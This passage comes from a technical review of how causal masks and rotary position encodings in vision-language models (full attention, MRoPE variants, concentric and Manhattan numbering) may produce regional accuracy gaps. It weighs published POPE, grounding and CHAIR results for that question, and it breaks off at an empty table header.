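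A shortage of context confined to the first few patches doesn't fit the paste experiment well either, because the raster model did worse over the upper part of the template. Such a shortage could make the extreme corner worse, but it could hardly cause a decline across many rows. This favours distance as the main cause, though not conclusively, since recognising a small object on a grey background may need more information from other patches than telling sky from ceiling does.

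The POPE results are inconclusive. POPE has 9,000 questions and the scores are near 87%, so the standard error is about 0.4 points for each model and 0.5 for the difference between two, if we treat the score as an accuracy and the questions as independent. CLIP's change of 0.1 points and SigLIP's of 0.4 are smaller than the standard error of the difference. DINOv2's drop of 2.1 points is larger, but it could still come from variation between training runs.

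POPE scores would also barely change if full attention improved accuracy in a corner of the image where the model had been weaker. Suppose 2% of the objects that are present lie entirely in that corner, and full attention raises the model's hit rate there by 15 points. Half the questions are about present objects, so the overall score would rise by $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 15 = 0.15$ points. A flat POPE score is therefore consistent with full attention closing the regional gap completely or having no effect.

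DINOv2's decline still shows that full attention can reduce accuracy. Its score on VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind people about their own photographs, fell from 51.4 to 45.8. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's lack of alignment with text. In their probes, mIoU after the connector was also lower with full attention, at 40.5 against 42.9. The language model's attention has not yet been applied at that point, so the connector itself must have learned a worse mapping. It was first trained with the language model frozen and using a mask that the language model had never used, which may be harder when the encoder's vectors start out further from text. That explanation is a guess, and SigLIP's mIoU after the connector rose from 31.4 to 32.4.

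Anyone with these six models could easily run the decisive experiment, which is to repeat the paste experiment on each model and add questions about absent objects. The causal and full-attention versions differ only in the mask, so any change in the accuracy map would be an effect of context.

### Ablations in other models

Kim and colleagues tested full attention as one of three changes in LLaViT. The first change gave image tokens their own learned query, key and value projections, which start as copies of the language model's. The researchers tested full attention only in combination with this change, so its effect without the separate projections is unknown.

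| Model and change | Vision-heavy benchmarks | Text and charts | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, separate projections | 44.7 | 30.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, plus full attention | 45.4 | 31.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate projections | 47.2 | 32.9 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plus full attention | 47.8 | 34.3 | 86.8 |

The clearest gain from full attention is 1.4 points on benchmarks that require reading text and charts, and it appears with both language models. Questions about objects show no consistent benefit. Pages of text often have headings in the top rows, where extra context helps most, so the gain on text and charts might include a regional effect. But Kim and colleagues did not break down any scores by region, and better mixing of information across the whole page would explain the gain equally well.

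The comparison by Wang and colleagues looks more favourable to full attention. They trained small models with a causal mask, with full attention among image tokens, and with their own modality-mutual attention. They used the same data and settings for each and averaged the results over three random seeds. Full attention scored about two and a half points higher than the causal mask on POPE with all three language models.

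| Language model | Causal mask | Full attention among image tokens | Modality-mutual attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 74.9 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 79.8 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.6 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

Full attention can't have produced these gains by correcting a lack of context in the top left corner, or any other shortage of context that follows raster order. The connector in these models is a resampler with 144 learned queries, so the causal mask follows the order of the queries rather than the rows of the image, and the first image token has no fixed place in the image.

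Concentric causal attention, which numbers patches in rings, supports this reading. In the same comparison, it raised the three POPE scores to 76.5, 81.9 and 81.4, even though a resampler's outputs have no centre or border for the rings to follow. Allowing more mixing among image tokens seems to help these models whether or not the mixing follows the image's geometry. The models also had short training schedules and low POPE scores, so they had more room to improve than the LLaVA-1.5 models.

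For Phi-3.5-Mini, Wang and colleagues also published precision and recall, so one can ask which kind of error fell. Recall, which is the hit rate, rose from 70.1% to 72.6% with full attention among image tokens, so misses became rarer. False alarms are harder to pin down. POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, which means that precision $P$ and hit rate $H$ determine the false-alarm rate:

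$$F = H \cdot \frac{1-P}{P} .$$

Precision rose from 92.6% to 94.8%, which implies that the false-alarm rate $F$ fell from 5.6% to 4.0%. But $F$ can also be calculated from accuracy, as $1 + H - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$, and the published accuracies of 82.2% for the causal model and 83.1% for the full-attention model imply that it rose from 5.7% to 6.4%. The precision is consistent with the headline score, which combines precision and recall, so the error is more likely to be in the accuracy, but only the fall in misses is reliable.

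Modality-mutual attention did better than full attention on POPE with every language model tested, even though it keeps the causal mask among image tokens. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of the question that image tokens could attend to, from none to all of it, and scores on POPE and two other benchmarks rose steadily as the share increased. Attending to the question evidently helps, perhaps because it lets the model emphasize the parts of the image that the question is about. On a raster grid, the top left corner could in principle gain as much as any other region, since patch 1 can attend to the whole question, but it could equally gain less, since patch 1 still can't attend to the patches around it.

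They report no accuracy by region either. Some of their benchmarks have categories such as "position" and "instance location", but these group questions by topic, not by where the object appears in the image. A model could get better at saying where objects are and still be worse at recognising them in one corner.

### Text-to-patch attention

The mask could also matter by changing which patches the question tokens attend to. In *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came across this while studying how to speed up models by discarding image tokens. A common method keeps the patches that get the most attention from the last token of the question. When they applied it at the second layer of the language model, the remaining patches clustered at the bottom of the image, whatever the image showed.

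Xu and colleagues attribute the clustering to causal attention. The causal mask can't be the direct cause, because it lets the last question token attend to every patch. It could act indirectly, by giving the bottom patches richer vectors, but the second layer is early for that to have happened. Distance is at least as good an explanation, because the bottom rows are closest to the question.

Xu and colleagues then replaced the text-based scores with attention among the patches, keeping the patches that other patches attend to most. Accuracy on four benchmarks was generally higher, and the advantage tended to grow as they discarded more tokens. Under a causal mask, though, early patches have more chances to receive attention, because every patch can attend to patch 1 but only patch 576 can attend to patch 576. Full attention among image tokens would remove this bias toward early patches.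 It wouldn't remove the opposite bias, toward late patches, in the question's attention if distance is the cause, and Xu and colleagues didn't test a model with full attention.

### Models with no causal mask at all

Diffusion vision-language models start with an answer made up entirely of placeholder tokens and replace them with words over a fixed number of steps, several at a time, rather than writing from left to right. At every step, each token can attend to all the others, including later ones, so all patches have the same context. Most of these models still use RoPE. If the causal mask were the only reason attention to the image depends on position, that dependence should disappear in these models.

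Full attention among image tokens doesn't remove accuracy gaps between image regions. In *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse*, Hong, Yoon and Hwang (2026) measured attention in two 8-billion-parameter models of this type, LLaDA-V and LaViDa. Answer tokens generally attended less to image tokens that were farther away. At similar distances, placeholders got more attention than image tokens, despite having almost no content. In total, the placeholders got about as much attention as the image. They call this *positional attention collapse*.

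They also divided RoPE's coordinate pairs into a fast half and a slow half. The fast pairs contributed most of the attention at short range, and the slow pairs contributed most at long range. This agrees with Barbero and colleagues' finding that slow pairs are the ones a model can use to attend over long distances. But in these models, even with the slow pairs, attention to the image remained weak at long range.

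This is the best evidence so far that a preference for nearby image tokens can exist without a causal mask. But the patches nearest to the answer are in the bottom rows, and photographs tend to show different things at the bottom than at the top, so some of the decline may reflect content rather than distance. Reversing the order of the patches, as Xing and colleagues did, would separate the two effects. Without a matched causal model for comparison, we also can't tell whether a mask would make the decline steeper. The decline is in attention, which is not the same as accuracy, and nobody has published a map of correct answers by region for a diffusion model.

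Hong and colleagues also tried to change the effect of distance directly by adjusting RoPE in the trained models, without further training. They multiplied the rotation angles by factors that rise smoothly from about 1 for the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions to about 1.01 for the slowest. This increased attention to distant image tokens. On RefCOCOg, which tests whether a model links a description to the right object, LaViDa improved from 36.9 to 39.5 with this change alone, while LLaDA-V stayed at 64.8.

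It isn't clear why this works. The adjustment turns a rotation of 90 degrees into one of 90.9 at most. On the usual account, a larger rotation means a greater distance, so this should put the image very slightly farther away. NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, two established methods that slow the rotation, should bring distant tokens closer. They raised LaViDa's RefCOCOg score to 39.6 but lowered LLaDA-V's from 64.8 to 61.9 and 59.3. These experiments confirm that attention depends on position, but they don't show that a shorter distance makes a model better at using the image.

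The hallucination results have further limitations. In LLaDA-V's descriptions of 500 COCO images, the share of sentences with at least one invented object fell from 29.4% to 27.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 9.5% to 8.3%. These errors are false alarms, whereas those in the paste experiment were misses. Hong and colleagues also measured them with a second correction switched on, which suppresses repetitive output and may account for the whole improvement. The invented objects have no recorded location, so the results don't show whether the model had been inventing more of them in one part of the image than in another.

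## Rotary encodings of rows and columns

Unlike full attention among image tokens, two-dimensional rotary encodings keep the causal mask. They change the position numbers instead, so that a patch's distance from the question depends on its row and column rather than its place in raster order. The usual version in language models is MRoPE, which *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced for a family of open models from Alibaba.

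### How MRoPE numbers an image

MRoPE replaces RoPE's single position number with three, $(t, h, w)$, for time, row (height) and column (width). A text token gets the same number three times, so the tenth token of a prompt is at $(10, 10, 10)$. All the tokens of one image share a time coordinate, and their other two coordinates count rows and columns. If the image starts at number $s$, the token in row $r$ and column $c$ is at

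$$p = (s,\; s + r - 1,\; s + c - 1).$$

After the image, text resumes at one more than the largest number used so far in any coordinate. For an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, that is $s + \max(H, W)$ in all three coordinates. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a prompt with 12 text tokens, a 16 by 16 grid of image tokens and 12 more text tokens. If numbering starts at zero, the text after the image resumes at 28, compared with 268 under one-dimensional numbering.

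The rotations work as before, except that each pair of coordinates in the query and key vectors now follows only one of the three position numbers. Write $a(j)$ for the axis that pair $j$ follows. The pair then turns by the angle $p_{a(j)}\theta_j$, and the score between a query at $p_x$ and a key at $p_a$ is

$$q^\top R(p_a - p_x)\, k ,$$

which depends only on the differences along the three axes. Between two text tokens the three differences are equal, so MRoPE reduces to ordinary RoPE. This matters because the language model learned to use ordinary RoPE before it ever received an image.

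Qwen2-VL's vision encoder also uses a two-dimensional RoPE, which is easy to confuse with MRoPE. The encoder processes only patches, so its position scheme can't affect their distance from the question, but it could affect the third route to a regional gap. LLaVA-1.5's encoder adds a learned vector for each location, whereas under two-dimensional RoPE, as Li and colleagues point out, position affects only the interactions between patches. An encoder of this kind has less opportunity to learn a preference for one location, although patches at the border still have neighbours on fewer sides. The encoder in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) combines two-dimensional RoPE with location vectors.

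### The 24 by 24 case

Qwen2-VL's connector merges each two by two block of patches into one image token, so a 24 by 24 grid of image tokens corresponds to an image of 672 by 672 pixels. I'll keep calling each cell of the grid a patch, as in the earlier example.

The last row and the last column are both at $s + 23$, so the first text token after the image is at $s + 24$ on every axis. Its offset from the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ is $(24,\, 25 - r,\, 25 - c)$.

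| Patch | Place in image | Steps to the text, raster numbering | MRoPE offset (time, row, column) | Image tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 576 | (24, 24, 24) | 1 |
| 24 | Top right | 553 | (24, 24, 1) | 24 |
| 300 | Next to the centre | 277 | (24, 12, 13) | 300 |
| 553 | Bottom left | 24 | (24, 1, 24) | 553 |
| 576 | Bottom right | 1 | (24, 1, 1) | 576 |

The top left corner is still the farthest from the text, but its position now differs from the bottom right corner's by 23 steps on each of two axes instead of 575 on one. This difference grows with the image's side length, whereas in raster numbering it grows with the area.

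(In practice the first token after the image is a marker that closes it, which adds one step to every offset for the question. A bug in the Transformers library, which SemanticDiff's *Fix Qwen2.5-VL temporal RoPE scaling applied to still images* documents, also shifted the time coordinate of still images. It moved all the patches of an image together, so it couldn't favour one region.)

The distances also depend on the image's shape. If an image has 10 rows and 40 columns, the text after it starts at $s + 40$. The image's bottom right corner is then $(40, 31, 1)$ from the start of the text, which is 1 step away in columns but 31 in rows.

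The last column of the table is the same as for LLaVA-1.5, because MRoPE doesn't change the causal mask. But context and distance no longer add up to a constant. The top right and bottom left corners have the same offsets with rows and columns swapped, $(24, 24, 1)$ and $(24, 1, 24)$, but the top right can attend to 24 image tokens and the bottom left to 553. If rows and columns had the same influence on attention, a difference in accuracy between these corners would suggest an effect of context, the encoder or the training data rather than distance. In the original MRoPE, however, rows and columns have very different influence.

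### How far the offsets turn the vectors

An offset affects attention only through the rotation it produces, and that rotation depends on which pairs encode each axis. The original MRoPE assigns the pairs in blocks. According to *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025), all the fast-rotating pairs encode time, the middle ones encode height and the slow-rotating ones encode width. The Qwen2.5-VL configuration file on Hugging Face assigns 16 pairs to time, 24 to height and 24 to width, and sets the RoPE base to 1,000,000, compared with 10,000 in the original RoPE.

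We can calculate from these settings how much the position scheme distinguishes one patch from another. The 16 time pairs turn by the same angle for every patch, so they do not distinguish between patches. The fastest height pair turns by about 1.8 degrees per row, or 42 degrees between the top and bottom rows. The fastest width pair turns by about 0.01 degrees per column, or less than a quarter of a degree across the whole image.

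Under MRoPE, none of the 64 pairs turns by more than 90 degrees between patch 1 and patch 576, whereas 28 would with one-dimensional numbering and the same base. Long-term decay is therefore weaker too. Chen and colleagues note that the decay bound applies to each axis separately. The position-dependent part of the bound falls by only about 2% from the nearest row to the farthest for the height pairs, and it hardly changes for the width pairs.

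So in a model with the original MRoPE, text-to-patch distance can produce at most a mild preference for some rows, and practically none for some columns. If such a model recognises objects better on the right of the image than on the left, the cause is almost certainly something else. (The time coordinate of a still image gives no help to either side. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) ties that axis to seconds of video, but all the patches of a still image share one value.)

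The same calculation shows a weakness. If the width pairs hardly turn from one column to the next, patch-to-patch attention hardly encodes columns either, and the language model has to get column positions from the encoder. The Qwen team changed the split because the uneven frequencies hampered the understanding of long videos, not because of this weakness. Qwen3-VL assigns successive pairs to time, height and width in a repeating cycle, a scheme called *interleaved MRoPE*.

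Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*, developed the interleaved split and got their best results with 24 pairs for time and 20 each for height and width. If the pairs are assigned in turn starting with time, and the base is 1,000,000 as in their training runs, the fastest height pair turns by about 46 degrees per row and the fastest width pair by about 37 degrees per column. Neighbouring columns become easy to tell apart, but text-to-patch attention now also depends on the column, which it barely did before. Interleaving therefore gives the language model better information about positions in the image, but also more scope to favour some regions.

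### Variants that change the layout

A designer can also change the coordinates themselves. Huang and colleagues found that MRoPE models concentrate attention on the top left corner of each image, the corner farthest from the text. If attention simply decayed with distance, that corner would get the least. They compare this to the *attention sinks* of text models, where the first few tokens receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. The attention has little to do with what the corner shows, so it doesn't mean that the model recognises objects better there.

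They proposed *spatial-reset*, which starts the row and column counts at zero for every image so that the sink falls on small position numbers, as it does in text. In the interleaved model, this raised the share of attention on the image in document questions from 16.0% to 28.1% at layer 20 and from 11.7% to 23.2% at layer 28, though the share fell slightly at layer 12. The reset shifts all the patches of an image together, so the distances from any text token to the top and bottom rows still differ by 23 steps.

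VideoRoPE centres the image on the text's line of equal coordinates. In the 24 by 24 case, the row coordinates would run from about 12 below the image's time coordinate to about 12 above it. The spread between the corners is again 23. VideoRoPE also uses the slowest pairs for time and the faster ones for rows and columns. HoPE, a video method unrelated to the text-model HoPE mentioned earlier, allocates frequencies the same way, and Huang and colleagues also group its layout with VideoRoPE's.

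IL-RoPE and Omni-RoPE, two methods for models that also generate images, set the row and column of every text token to zero and count the image's rows and columns from zero. This reverses the gradient, so the top left patch has the same row and column as the text, and the bottom right patch is 23 steps away on each axis. If distance from the text lowers accuracy, this layout should move the weak region from the top left to the bottom right.

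Huang and colleagues trained a model with each of these schemes, using Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, the same frozen encoder and about two million training examples for each. The next table gives average scores on image benchmarks, grounding tests from the RefCOCO family, and DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents. *Grounding* means drawing a box around an object that a phrase describes, such as "the man in the red shirt".

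| Position scheme | Image average | Grounding average | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional RoPE | 65.7 | 73.5 | 82.9 |
| Original MRoPE | 65.2 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| Interleaved MRoPE without reset | 65.9 | 74.4 | 82.3 |
| Interleaved MRoPE with spatial-reset | 66.7 | 75.9 | 83.7 |
| VideoRoPE | 60.6 | 72.6 | 60.1 |
| HoPE | 60.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| Interleaved, with zero coordinates for text | 58.3 | 68.2 | 77.3 |

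The first two rows are the most relevant because they compare one-dimensional RoPE with the original MRoPE, which cuts the largest difference in distance from 575 steps to 23 in the running example. The averages moved by half a point or less, in opposite directions. If distance lowered the one-dimensional model's accuracy by many points in the upper part of every image, one would expect a clearer gain. This isn't proof, because the original MRoPE also encodes columns badly, which could offset a gain from the smaller difference in distance. The encoding in the third row doesn't have that problem, but it still gains only 0.2 points on images and 0.9 on grounding over one-dimensional RoPE. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences this small may be noise.

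The poor results lower down have causes other than regional gaps. In VideoRoPE's layout, the coordinates of a large image can overlap with those used later for the answer. Huang and colleagues think the model then processes its own words as parts of the image, and they observed it generating endless strings such as "1111…". Giving text zero coordinates makes its encoding differ from the ordinary RoPE that the pretrained language model depends on. The drop in that row is therefore little evidence of whether the weak region moved, and Huang and colleagues didn't report accuracy by region.

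### Why one set of coordinates can't treat all patches alike

Every layout so far leaves a difference between the corners. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no layout can avoid this if each token has a single set of coordinates.

They start by defining what equal treatment would mean. Different patches should of course get different amounts of attention when they show different things. What shouldn't matter is location. Text-to-patch attention is *spatially neutral* if, for a text token $x$ and any two patches $a$ and $b$ of the same image,

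$$q^\top R(p_a - p_x)\, k \;=\; q^\top R(p_b - p_x)\, k \qquad \text{for all vectors } q \text{ and } k .$$

In words, if two patches had identical content, the text token would give them the same score wherever they were.

The condition has to hold for all vectors, so one may choose a $q$ and a $k$ that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This choice picks out one entry of the rotation matrix on each side. Going through all the entries shows that the two matrices must be the same:

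$$R(p_a - p_x) = R(p_b - p_x).$$

Next they use the fact that rotations add up. Going from patch $a$ to patch $b$ is the same as going from $a$ back to the text token and from there to $b$:

$$R(p_b - p_a) = R(p_a - p_x)^\top R(p_b - p_x).$$

If the two rotations on the right are equal, the first undoes the second, and the product is the identity matrix $I$. So $R(p_b - p_a) = I$ for every pair of patches. Conversely, if $R(p_b - p_a) = I$, multiplying both sides by $R(p_a - p_x)$ gives back the neutrality condition.

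If the rotation between two patches is $I$, patch-to-patch attention can't distinguish their positions. A shared set of coordinates therefore can't both treat all patches alike relative to the text and encode how the patches are arranged. This holds for any choice of frequencies. A rotation through a full circle also equals $I$, but the offsets would have to produce full circles in every pair of dimensions at once. The limit also applies to Circle-RoPE, which places the patches on a ring so that they are all equally far from the text, because RoPE rotates by the difference along each axis and not by the straight-line distance.

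I don't see a way around the proof, but it shows only that the encoding lets location influence the score for some queries and keys. A trained model might learn queries and keys for which this influence is tiny, for instance by relying on slow pairs, and would then treat the patches almost alike. Experiments are needed to tell whether the remaining inequality does any harm.

### Four configurations

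Liu and colleagues solve this by giving each patch two sets of coordinates. The first is the usual set. The second places every patch of the image at the same neutral point, which is $(s, s, s)$ for ordinary text coordinates. They can then turn location differences on or off separately in text-to-patch and patch-to-patch attention, which gives four configurations. The text's coordinates don't change.

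In the 24 by 24 case, $(s, s, s)$ is the position of patch 1, in the top left corner. The neutral setting therefore puts every patch at an offset of $(24, 24, 24)$ from the first text token, which makes them all as distant as patch 1, previously the farthest.

Liu and colleagues first applied the four configurations to released Qwen3-VL models without further training. In the next table, the visual score is an average over 10 general image understanding benchmarks, and the spatial score is an average over 4 spatial reasoning benchmarks. For grounding, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

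| Model and measure | Original | No text-to-patch differences | No patch-to-patch differences | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, visual | 70.3 | 70.5 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 2B, spatial | 43.6 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| 2B, grounding | 82.4 | 82.5 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| 4B, visual | 75.9 | 76.0 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| 4B, spatial | 49.4 | 49.7 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| 4B, grounding | 87.1 | 87.0 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| 8B, visual | 78.4 | 78.1 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
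| 8B, spatial | 49.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 48.4 |
| 8B, grounding | 86.1 | 86.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Removing the text-to-patch differences changed the visual and spatial scores by at most 0.4 points and hardly affected grounding. Removing the patch-to-patch differences lowered the grounding score from 82.4 to 18.5 in the 2B model and from 86.1 to 5.3 in the 8B model. The released models evidently rely on the patches' positions relative to each other and very little on each patch's distance from the text.

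The implication for regional gaps depends on how distance lowers accuracy. On one account, a distant patch gets too little attention in absolute terms because words near the question draw attention away from it. Suppose this alone made a model 18 points less accurate in the top left corner than in the bottom right, as large a gap as in Xing and colleagues' paste experiment, with an even decline in between. Moving every patch to the top left's offset would then lower average accuracy by about 9 points. The visual scores instead changed by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. The benchmarks are less demanding in this respect than a task with a small object on a grey template, but an effect of that size should still have been visible.

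On the other account, a distant patch loses out to nearer patches of the same image. Attention weights are shares of a total, so only the differences between scores matter. The weight of patch $a$ relative to patch $b$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_{x,a}}{\alpha_{x,b}} = \exp(a_{x,a} - a_{x,b}),$$

and in the neutral setting this ratio depends only on what the two patches contain. The top left corner would then gain what the bottom right loses. Average accuracy could stay flat while the gap closed completely.

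The flat averages count against the first account for offsets of the size that MRoPE produces, but leave the second open. Much larger offsets may have a different effect. When Huang and colleagues widened the interval between image and text to match one-dimensional numbering, the DocVQA score fell to 70.4, and the model wrote fluent text that ignored the image. Distance alone doesn't explain that failure, because their model with ordinary one-dimensional RoPE, where the top of the page is about as far away, scored 82.9.

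### The same configurations in fresh trainings

A released model was trained entirely with the text-to-patch differences in place and may have learned to compensate for them. To test whether these differences do harm during training, Liu and colleagues trained new models with the Qwen3-VL architecture at two sizes. They initialized the language model from Qwen3, a text-only model, and the connector from random values. Within each size, the four configurations shared their starting parameters, data and settings. The scores below are averages over three random seeds.

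The vision encoder may have already been adapted to interleaved MRoPE at the start. It came from the finished Qwen3-VL, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training the encoder together with the language model for most of the process.

"Strict" grounding in the table requires an overlap of at least 0.9 instead of 0.5.

| Model and measure | Original | No text-to-patch differences | No patch-to-patch differences | Neither |
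|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, visual | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| 2B, spatial | 34.9 | 36.1 | 34.6 | 35.4 |
| 2B, grounding | 82.5 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| 2B, strict grounding | 19.3 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| 4B, visual | 62.0 | 62.4 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| 4B, spatial | 38.0 | 39.3 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
| 4B, grounding | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| 4B, strict grounding | 28.0 | 29.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

Removing the text-to-patch differences raised strict grounding scores by 1.2 points at both model sizes. The scores varied by 0.3 to 0.7 points between seeds, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points for the 2B model and 0.4 for the 4B model. The gain is probably real, though three seeds are few. Ordinary grounding, the more relevant measure for regional gaps in recognition, improved by only 0.4 and 0.1 points, which is within the noise. The models found the right object about as often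 as before but drew somewhat more exact boxes around it.

In the third column, ordinary grounding in the 2B model fell by 0.3 points when it was trained without patch-to-patch differences, compared with 64 points when Liu and colleagues switched them off in a finished model. The larger drop shows that the released models had come to depend on this information, but a model that never had it can apparently get nearly all of it from the encoder, which has its own information about where each patch is. Text tokens can find the right place in the image even when the position scheme treats all patches alike, because the encoder's location information is part of the patch vectors, which the neutral setting doesn't change.

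Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other position schemes, using one seed each. Removing the text-to-patch differences improved strict grounding by 2.8 points (2B) and 1.4 points (4B) with VideoRoPE, and by 9.1 and 7.3 points with HoPE. Both schemes give rows and columns faster pairs, so the same offset produces more rotation, which may explain why removing it helped more. It doesn't explain why the gains were larger with HoPE than with VideoRoPE.

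The most informative variant is IL-RoPE, which gives text a row and column of zero. The neutral point is then also zero, so every patch has the same row and column as the text, as only the top left corner did before. Strict grounding in the 4B model rose by 1.5 points. With interleaved MRoPE, the neutral setting places every patch as far from the text as the farthest one, and the gain was 1.2 points. The gains are similar even though one change moves patches closer to the text and the other moves them farther away. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from treating patches equally rather than bringing them closer, although a single run is weak evidence.

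All of these scores are averages over whole images. Liu and colleagues didn't report accuracy by region, and none of their benchmarks measures hallucination, so there are no regional figures for misses or false alarms. A gain of 1.2 points could come from a large improvement in the top left corner or a small one everywhere. The grounding tests could partly show which, because every described object has a box with a known position. All four configurations are tested on the same questions about the same objects, so comparing each region's accuracy across configurations would avoid the usual confounds of natural photographs. The paste experiment would be an even cleaner test, and on the released models it would require only switching between the two sets of coordinates, with no training.

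## Schemes that shorten or even out the distance from text to patches

Liu and colleagues gave each patch two sets of coordinates so that text tokens could attend to all patches alike. Most other attempts to correct for distance keep a single set and renumber the patches, usually to bring the whole image closer to the question.

### Numbering by distance from the border

In concentric causal attention, which Xing and colleagues proposed, every patch on the image's border has the number 1, every patch in the next ring has the number 2, and so on inwards. On the 24 by 24 grid, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ gets

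$$m = \min(r,\; c,\; 25-r,\; 25-c),$$

so the numbers run from 1 to 12 and the question starts at 13. The average patch is then 8.5 steps from the first question token instead of 288.5, and the difference between the nearest and farthest patches falls from 575 steps to 11.

*MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Manhattan causal attention, which gives each patch a number equal to its Manhattan distance from the nearest corner, meaning the rows plus the columns between them. The number ranges from 0 at the four corners to 22 at the four central patches.

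Both schemes also change the mask so that a patch can attend only to patches with the same or a lower number. The table shows the effect on a 6 by 6 grid. Each cell gives the number of steps from the patch to the first question token, followed by the number of patches it can attend to.

| Patch | Raster | Concentric | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left corner | 36 / 1 | 3 / 20 | 5 / 4 |
| Top edge, column 3 | 34 / 3 | 3 / 20 | 3 / 24 |
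| Row 2, column 2 | 29 / 8 | 2 / 32 | 3 / 24 |
| Centre (row 3, column 3) | 22 / 15 | 1 / 36 | 1 / 36 |
| Bottom edge, column 3 | 4 / 33 | 3 / 20 | 3 / 24 |
| Bottom right corner | 1 / 36 | 3 / 20 | 5 / 4 |

The top and bottom of the image are now equal, as are the left and right, but the centre has both the shortest distance and the most context. Raster order gives the bottom right corner an advantage, and both schemes move that advantage to the centre rather than removing it. Zhao and colleagues say that concentric numbering redirects the question's attention towards the centre. Their own scheme does the same more steeply, with a difference of 22 steps instead of 11 on the full grid.

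The Manhattan mask may also create a new problem by leaving corner patches with too little context. A corner patch can attend only to the four corners, however large the grid is, so it has about as little context as the first few patches under a causal mask. The linear probes in *From Drop-off to Recovery* classified those first patches poorly.

With concentric numbering, as in raster order, patches closer to the text can also attend to more patches. On the 24 by 24 grid, a patch $d$ steps from the first question token can attend to $576 - 4(d-1)^2$ patches. Xing and colleagues didn't test the numbering or the mask alone, although it would be easy to train a model with concentric numbers and an ordinary causal mask, or the reverse.

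### How large the gain on POPE is

Xing and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with concentric attention and compared it with published results for the original model. On POPE, the concentric model's average accuracy was 86.86% with COCO images, compared with 81.38% for the original. It was 86.99% compared with 79.13% with A-OKVQA images, and 85.69% compared with 78.99% with GQA images.

One can separate the misses from the false alarms in these averages. Because POPE is balanced, accuracy $A$ and the F1 score $f$, which combines precision and recall, determine the hit rate:

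$$H = \frac{f\,(1-A)}{1-f}.$$

On COCO, the hit rate is 72.8% for the original model and 77.7% for the concentric one. Their false-alarm rates, averaged over the three sets of absent objects, are 10.0% and 4.0%. More than half of the accuracy gain therefore comes from fewer false alarms. The paste experiment measured only misses, so it provides no evidence of a regional gap in false alarms.

The baseline is also doubtful. Xing and colleagues took its scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining the model. *Mitigating Hallucination for Large Vision Language Model by Inter-Modality Correlation Calibration Decoding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists identical figures as results of nucleus sampling, in which the model draws its answer at random from the most likely options. Random draws can flip correct answers in either direction, so they could add to both kinds of error. If the concentric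 model always gave its most likely answer, the comparison would favour it regardless of its numbering.

Other reports disagree on the baseline. Li and colleagues got 79.7% for LLaVA-1.5 across the three collections with greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest answer. That is almost the same as with sampling. Zhao and colleagues list 79.8% for greedy decoding and 86.0% for beam search, which compares several candidate answers, against 86.5% for both the concentric and the Manhattan model. Their 79.8% is labelled greedy, but it equals the average of the sampled scores that Xing and colleagues used. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder and an ordinary causal mask scored 86.8 on POPE, about the same as the concentric model.

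So the baselines for what should be nearly the same model differ by more than the claimed gain. Concentric attention may well improve POPE scores, but a gain of about two points, as in the matched comparison in *Seeing is Understanding*, seems more plausible than five or more.

The caption results are stronger for the Manhattan scheme than for the concentric one. They use CHAIR, which measures how often image descriptions mention objects that aren't there, so the errors are again false alarms. At least one invented object appeared in 46.2% of the original model's descriptions and 43.0% of the concentric model's. With 500 images, that 3.2-point difference is about one standard error if we treat the two sets of descriptions as independent. For the Manhattan model, Zhao and colleagues report a fall from 47.0% to 38.0%, which would be almost three standard errors with the same number of images.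 The Manhattan model and its baseline both mentioned 76.6% of the objects present, so the improvement didn't come just from naming fewer things.

### A better average with the same gap

Even a real gain in hit rate doesn't show that a regional gap has shrunk. Suppose a model's hit rate is $L$ in its weak region and $L + g$ in its strong one, and a share $w$ of the objects lies in the strong region. Its average hit rate is then

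$$\bar{H} = L + wg .$$

A design can raise this average by improving accuracy in the weak region or by moving the strong region to where there are more objects. If the gap stayed at 18 points, about the range in the paste experiment, and the strong region's share of objects rose from 40% to 67%, the average would rise by $0.27 \times 18 \approx 4.9$ points. This equals the whole difference in hit rate between the original and concentric models on COCO.

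Such a shift is plausible because the main objects in photographs tend to be near the middle. The best evidence on whether it happened comes from variants that Zhao and colleagues trained.

| Numbering | Patches nearest the text | Different position numbers | POPE accuracy | Descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
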